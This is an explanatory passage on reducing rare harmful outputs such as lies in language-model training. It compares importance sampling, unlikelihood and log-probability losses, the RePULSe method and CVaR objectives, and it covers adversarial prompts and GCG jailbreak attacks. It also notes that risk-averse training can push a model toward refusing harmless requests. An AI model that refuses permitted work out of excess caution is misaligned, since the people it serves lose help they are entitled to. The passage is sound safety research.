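Penalties on similar lies stop helping once all lies of that kind are rare. Training almost never samples a one-in-a-million lie, and even if the developer could compute the expected update against it exactly, that update would be tiny because such a rare lie barely affects average reward. Drawing lies from another source fixes the sampling problem but leaves the expected update tiny. For a stronger push, the developer has to train for something other than average reward.

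### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used to measure rare failures, can also supply samples for training. Suppose again that the policy lies once in a million replies and the proposal distribution lies half the time. Each sampled lie gets a weight of 0.000002, so it lowers the log-odds of lying by 0.0000004 instead of 0.2. The table compares runs of a million rollouts, treating p as constant.

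| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lies sampled | about 1 | about 500,000 |
| Fall in log-odds per sampled lie | 0.2 | 0.0000004 |
| Expected fall over the run | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

More than a third of ordinary runs would never sample the lie, and importance sampling removes this dependence on chance. But the lie's probability falls by the same amount on average, because the importance weights exactly undo the change in the sampling distribution, as *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also points out. Cutting that probability tenfold still takes about 45 million rollouts. The method doesn't reduce average reward, because it leaves the objective unchanged.

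With so little noise, the developer could try a much higher learning rate. Multiplying it by 500,000 would make each sampled lie lower the log-odds by 0.2 at first. Each lie's weight is proportional to p, so the effect would shrink as p fell, and cutting p tenfold would take about 90 samples. This works only if all honest answers earn the same reward. If the rewards for two honest answers differ by 0.1, the same learning rate could move their logits by thousands in one step. The developer would have to raise the rate for lies alone, which amounts to dropping the lies' weights and changes the objective.

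The proposal also has to be able to produce every lie that the policy can, or the estimate will leave some out. Angell and colleagues guarantee this by mixing the steered model's token probabilities with those of the original model. In another of their techniques, the steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. Both techniques keep the samples closer to what the original model would write, which makes the weights less variable. The ideal proposal would be the original model's distribution restricted to harmful replies, but sampling from that is generally infeasible.

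### Three ways to penalize a known lie

Suppose the developer already has an example of the lie and can penalize it at every update. How much each update lowers the probability of the lie depends on the loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimize.

If the loss is the lie's probability, p, its gradient with respect to the lie's logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as the lie becomes rarer, just as in ordinary policy gradient. The unlikelihood loss from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), −log(1 − p), has gradient p, which also shrinks toward zero. If the loss is log p, the gradient is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the lie becomes rarer.

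| Loss | Gradient for the lie's logit | Fall in log-odds per update at p = 0.2 | At p = one in a million | Updates to go from one in a million to one in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | p(1 − p) | 0.032 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 45 million |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 45 million |
| log p | 1 − p | 0.16 | 0.2 | 12 |

So having an example of the lie isn't enough, because with either of the first two losses, a developer could show it to the model millions of times and barely change the lie's probability.

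For a reply of many tokens, trainers usually apply the unlikelihood loss to each token separately. Zhao and colleagues note that this loss gives each token the gradient from lowering its log-probability, multiplied by π/(1 − π), where π is the token's probability. If a lie depends on one token with a probability of one in a million, and the tokens around it have probabilities of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.000001 for that token and 9 for each of the others, so the loss mostly penalizes harmless words. If the lie instead consists of 20 tokens with probabilities of 0.5, every multiplier is 1, so at first the loss is as strong as lowering the log-probability directly. Zhao and colleagues expect unlikelihood to work well early in training and badly on rare outputs, but they didn't test it.

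### Side effects of a penalty that doesn't fade

The log-probability loss has no minimum because log p can fall without limit, so the updates continue long after the lie has become too rare to matter. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Yi Ren's thesis, points out that many methods of this kind reverse the sign of the learning rate, and so lack the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent.

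The loss also changes the probabilities of other outputs, because each penalty raises their logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three honest answers, A, B and C, and a lie with a one-in-a-million probability. The table shows the effect of penalizing the lie 16 times at η = 0.1, with no other training.

| Output | Starting probability | After 16 penalties |
|---|---|---|
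| A | 60% | 76% |
| B | 30% | 19% |
| C | 10% | 5% |
| Lie | 1 in a million | 1 in 11.5 million |

The lie's probability was already almost zero, so nearly all the probability A gained came from B and C, which training never penalized. If A's reward is 0.9 and the other two have a reward of 1, this shift lowers the average reward by about 0.016, while the lie had been lowering it by only 0.000001.

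When most of the probability is on one output, penalizing an unlikely one can lower the probability of every output except the most likely one. Ren and Sutherland called this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that they found it even in a simple classifier, because it results from combining softmax with a negative gradient. The effect is harmful if the most likely output is a bad answer. If a common lie had a probability of 0.6 and the honest answer 0.4, penalizing a different, very rare lie would make the common lie more common.

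Penalizing a token changes the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities because the gradient also raises their logits, and raises the most probable tokens' logits most. *SPS* (2026) attributes the squeezing to softmax's normalization, but normalization alone leaves those ratios unchanged. The formula in its proof lowers only the penalized token's logit, which multiplies the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor.

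*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same pattern for a loss that lowers the probability itself, where each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the product of its probability and the penalized token's. The update has the same direction as with the log-probability loss and differs only in size. If the three honest answers earned equal rewards, ordinary policy gradient would on average also raise A to 76% while making the lie 11.5 times rarer, but it would need more than 60 million rollouts. In practice, even small differences in reward between the honest answers would matter far more over that many rollouts.

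Much of the later work on squeezing concerns DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of replies and so can penalize ones that the policy would hardly ever produce. DPO shrinks its updates once the policy clearly separates the two replies. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that this shrinking is often not enough for "easy negatives", bad replies to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the part of the gradient that pushes down the bad reply can remain too large.

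The proposed remedies tend to weaken the downward push on rare outputs. "Gradient-Gated DPO" reduces the effective learning rate when the rejected reply's probability falls below a threshold. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) computes gradients after a small shift in the logits. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this raised the probability of the preferred replies and stopped the model's most confident replies from gaining probability, but it also slowed the fall of the rejected replies. This suits a developer who mainly wants better answers. A developer who wants to make a one-in-a-million lie much rarer needs the push that these methods reduce, and another way to protect the good answers.

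### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model to produce bad replies and lowers the log-probability of those replies under the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues at the same time to preserve average reward. The developer needs a reward model that gives bad replies low scores, but doesn't need a list of them in advance.

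The method starts from a target distribution that favors replies with low rewards:

σ(y) ∝ π(y) × e^(−λr(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and λ sets how strongly the target favors bad replies. In the two-output example, the odds of a lie under the target are e^λ times the odds under the policy. If the policy lies once in a million replies, lies make up about 2% of the target at λ = 10 and 99.8% at λ = 20. The factor π(y) keeps the target focused on bad replies that the policy might actually give, instead of on random gibberish.

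Nobody can sample from this target directly, so the second model, the proposal, learns to approximate it. It can start as a copy of the policy, and it keeps training because the target changes whenever the policy does. Zhao and colleagues chose a loss that penalizes the proposal for missing parts of the target, because a proposal that always produced the same insult would give the policy no training against other insults.

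At each step, RePULSe samples replies from the proposal, weights them to correct for its differences from the target, and uses them to train the proposal and lower their probability under the policy. It also samples replies from the policy for an ordinary REINFORCE update. The policy's parameters change by

η × [E_π((r − b)∇ log π) − ω × E_σ(∇ log π)],

where E_π is an average over the policy's replies, E_σ is an average over the target's, and ω is the weight on suppressing bad replies.

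In the two-output example, the added term lowers the log-odds of lying by 2ηω(σ − p) per update, where σ is now the share of lies in the target. With ω = 0.1 and λ = 10, this is about 0.0004 when p is one in a million, roughly 2,000 times the ordinary push. If p falls further, σ falls too, so the push eventually fades again. A higher λ or a larger reward gap delays this. For example, if a bad reply scores five points below a good one and λ is 5, the push stays strong until bad replies are rarer than about one in 70 billion.

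A simpler target contains only replies that score below a threshold. The added term is then ω times the gradient of log p, so the push doesn't fade as long as the proposal keeps finding lies. Zhao and colleagues found that this version performed worse in limited tests. They suspect it gives the proposal too little guidance, because a batch with no replies below the threshold provides no signal.

The RePULSe paper shows that, for a single prompt, RePULSe has the same expected update as REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low-reward replies. With the threshold target, the penalty for a lie is ω/p, where p is the probability of the lie. For a one-in-a-million lie and ω = 0.1, the penalty is 100,000. REINFORCE would apply it in one very large step, if it ever sampled the lie. RePULSe spreads it over many sampled lies, each of which lowers the log-odds of lying by about 0.02.

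The added loss can easily make bad replies more likely, as happened in another version. Zhao and colleagues first tried running REINFORCE on the proposal's replies, with their average reward as the baseline. Nearly all of those replies were bad, so training reinforced the ones that were less bad than average, and the policy soon learned to produce them. The researchers avoided this by lowering the probability of every sampled reply.

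### How well RePULSe worked

RePULSe did better than REINFORCE and PPO in the DistilGPT2 experiment described earlier. The prompt was "This man is a", and the reward was a classifier's score for how non-toxic the completion was. RePULSe kept lowering the probability of bad completions throughout training, while barely reducing average reward. By the end, the policy typically generated neutral phrases such as "member member", while the proposal followed the same first word with a vulgar one, so it was still sampling nearby failures that the policy had almost stopped producing.

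The policy had also become repetitive, because nothing in the reward favored fluent text. A strong KL penalty made its completions much more varied. With a KL penalty, however, the policy with the highest average return (reward minus the KL penalty) still produces some bad outputs, so any policy that produces fewer must have a lower return. In the runs with the strong penalty, which used three random seeds, RePULSe reached lower probabilities of bad output than REINFORCE with extra penalties for low-reward replies, at similar average return.

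Zhao and colleagues then tested two chat models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted a reply as bad if it scored below a cut-off they had chosen after reading examples. The cut-offs were strict, so they counted mostly egregious replies and missed some bad ones.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reply length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | about −7 to 7 | about −10 to 10 |
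| A reply is bad if it scores below | −5 | −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Held-out prompts and replies per prompt | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |

RePULSe samples from two models, so each update takes about twice as much computation. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe got half as many policy updates. It still offered a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad replies on both language models tested, though on SmolLM the improvement was at the lower rates of bad replies. RePULSe's advantage was larger when every method got the same number of policy updates.

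One comparison used the same added loss but drew the replies from the policy itself. It did worse than RePULSe, which suggests that the learned proposal helped. Because the weights in this method add up to one, the added loss still applies when a batch contains only equally good honest replies, and it lowers their probability.

RePULSe could still reduce average return. The best values of ω were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced return too much, and lower ones left too many bad replies.

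The researchers also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which repeatedly replaces tokens in a suffix added to the prompt to make a chosen harmful reply more likely. They sampled 1,000 replies to each attacked prompt and counted the attack as successful if any was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but they tested only ten prompts.

These experiments show that deliberately sampling bad replies can help, but not that the method works on one-in-a-million failures in large models. Each SmolLM configuration produced 500,000 evaluation replies across its ten seeds, and each Llama configuration produced 50,000 across five, so a failure that rare would probably not have appeared.

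The relatively strong KL penalties also meant that the models had little left to gain from more training. Doubling the number of updates improved the standard methods only modestly, so RePULSe lost little by making half as many. With weaker penalties, the models were still improving, and the standard methods with twice as many updates did far better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to eventually outperform them in those settings too, but they didn't have the compute to check.

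The proposal learns from the bad replies it samples, and this is the biggest obstacle when lies are very rare. If it starts as a copy of a policy that lies once in a million replies, it will usually have to sample about a million replies before it finds a lie to learn from. A developer could start instead from a steered model or one fine-tuned on known lies, but might then miss the kinds of lie the policy would tell. The proposal is also a model trained to behave badly, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious harm if someone leaked or stole it.

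### Training on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, such as the worst 1% when α = 0.01. Training on CVaR instead of average reward seems well suited to rare lies. Policy-gradient methods for doing this date back at least to *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014).

In the two-output example, suppose first that lies are rarer than α. The worst share then contains all the lies and some honest answers, so

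CVaR = 1 − p/α.

The push against lying is 1/α times as strong as in ordinary training. At α = 0.01, cutting the rate of lying from one in a million to one in 10 million takes about 450,000 rollouts instead of 45 million. The next tenfold cut still takes ten times as many rollouts, because the push remains proportional to p.

If lies are more common than α, the worst share contains only lies and CVaR is 0. Making lies slightly rarer doesn't change CVaR, so the gradient is zero. A policy that lies in 20% of its replies would get no correction from training on the worst 1%. *Return Capping* (2025) describes this problem for any task with discrete rewards, and notes that it is most likely early in training. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds that researchers often overlook the problem because they assume continuous rewards.

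CVaR training also wastes samples. At α = 0.01, the standard method uses only the ten worst rollouts in a batch of 1,000. If the model lies in one rollout per million, those ten would all be honest in 99.9% of batches. "Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" calculates that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/α, and that sampling directly from the worst outcomes would restore it. Its method does this by making high-risk conditions more common in the training environment. Zhao and colleagues point out that this requires a setting the developer can adjust to produce bad outcomes, which language models generally don't have.

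Other remedies reuse what the policy already does well. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a policy trained on average reward with one trained to avoid risk. But neither policy learns to produce bad outputs, so Zhao and colleagues would expect the mixture to have the same shortage of samples as standard training.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied CVaR to language models in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained each model so that users could choose α afterward. A second network learns the reward threshold that separates the worst outcomes from the rest, and the chosen α adjusts some of the policy's parameters. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, this performed about as well as training a separate model for each α. The training replies still come from the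 policy itself, so the method doesn't make a very rare lie any easier to find.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports that risk-sensitive training improved the worst 25% of outcomes compared with a risk-neutral baseline. The gains were largest on examples where safety labels and user preferences disagreed. But the worst 25% includes many mediocre replies, and removing a lie that occurs once in a million samples would raise its average by only 0.000004 at Δ = 1.

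The loss in average reward depends on what the policy gives up to avoid bad outcomes. Suppose refusing a request always earns 0.8, while attempting it earns 1 in 99% of cases and 0 in the other 1%, for an average of 0.99. Training on the worst 1% of outcomes favors refusing, because the worst 1% of attempts earn 0. The policy then earns 0.19 less on average than if it had attempted the request. Training on the worst 10% favors attempting, because the worst 10% of attempts still average 0.9. Liu and colleagues also warn that too much caution can make a model less helpful or less varied, and give this as a reason to let users choose α.

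### Choosing prompts that make failures common

A developer can look for prompts on which the lies are common, instead of looking for rare lies on ordinary prompts. In red-teaming, people or another model trained to do so search for these prompts, while GCG optimizes the prompt text directly. Sometimes an ordinary rewording is enough, as with the earlier question about xenophobic attitudes.

Ordinary policy gradient works quickly on these prompts. If the policy lies in 20% of its replies to one of them, about 5,000 rollouts reduce the rate to one in 1,000. In a tabular policy, this training would not change the lying rate on the original prompt. In a network with a relative overlap of 0.5 between the two prompts, a lying rate of one in a million on the original prompt would fall to about one in 16 million. With an overlap of 0.1, it would fall to about one in 1.7 million. As the arithmetic-puzzle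 experiment showed, a network can learn to treat recognizably different prompts differently, so prompts that resemble real use are likely to help more than strange strings of characters.

The developer can also supply the start of a bad reply. The policy in the earlier example opens with an odd phrase once in 1,000 rollouts and lies in half of those rollouts. Starting every training rollout with that phrase makes the expected update to the lie's logit 1,000 times larger, because every rollout then reaches the point where the policy chooses whether to lie. This teaches the policy to be honest after the phrase, but not to avoid the phrase. It helps only with lies whose openings the developer already knows.

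Zhao and colleagues see their method as a complement to adversarial prompts. Once a developer has found a risky prompt, the usual next step is to sample replies from the policy and pick out the bad ones for training. A learned proposal could find more bad replies, especially as the policy improves and the prompt produces them less often.

Training on risky prompts leaves fewer rollouts for ordinary ones and can lower average reward if the model becomes too cautious. If it learns to refuse one harmless request in 1,000, and each refusal lowers reward by 1, the average falls by 0.001. That is 1,000 times the reduction from a one-in-a-million lie with the same penalty.
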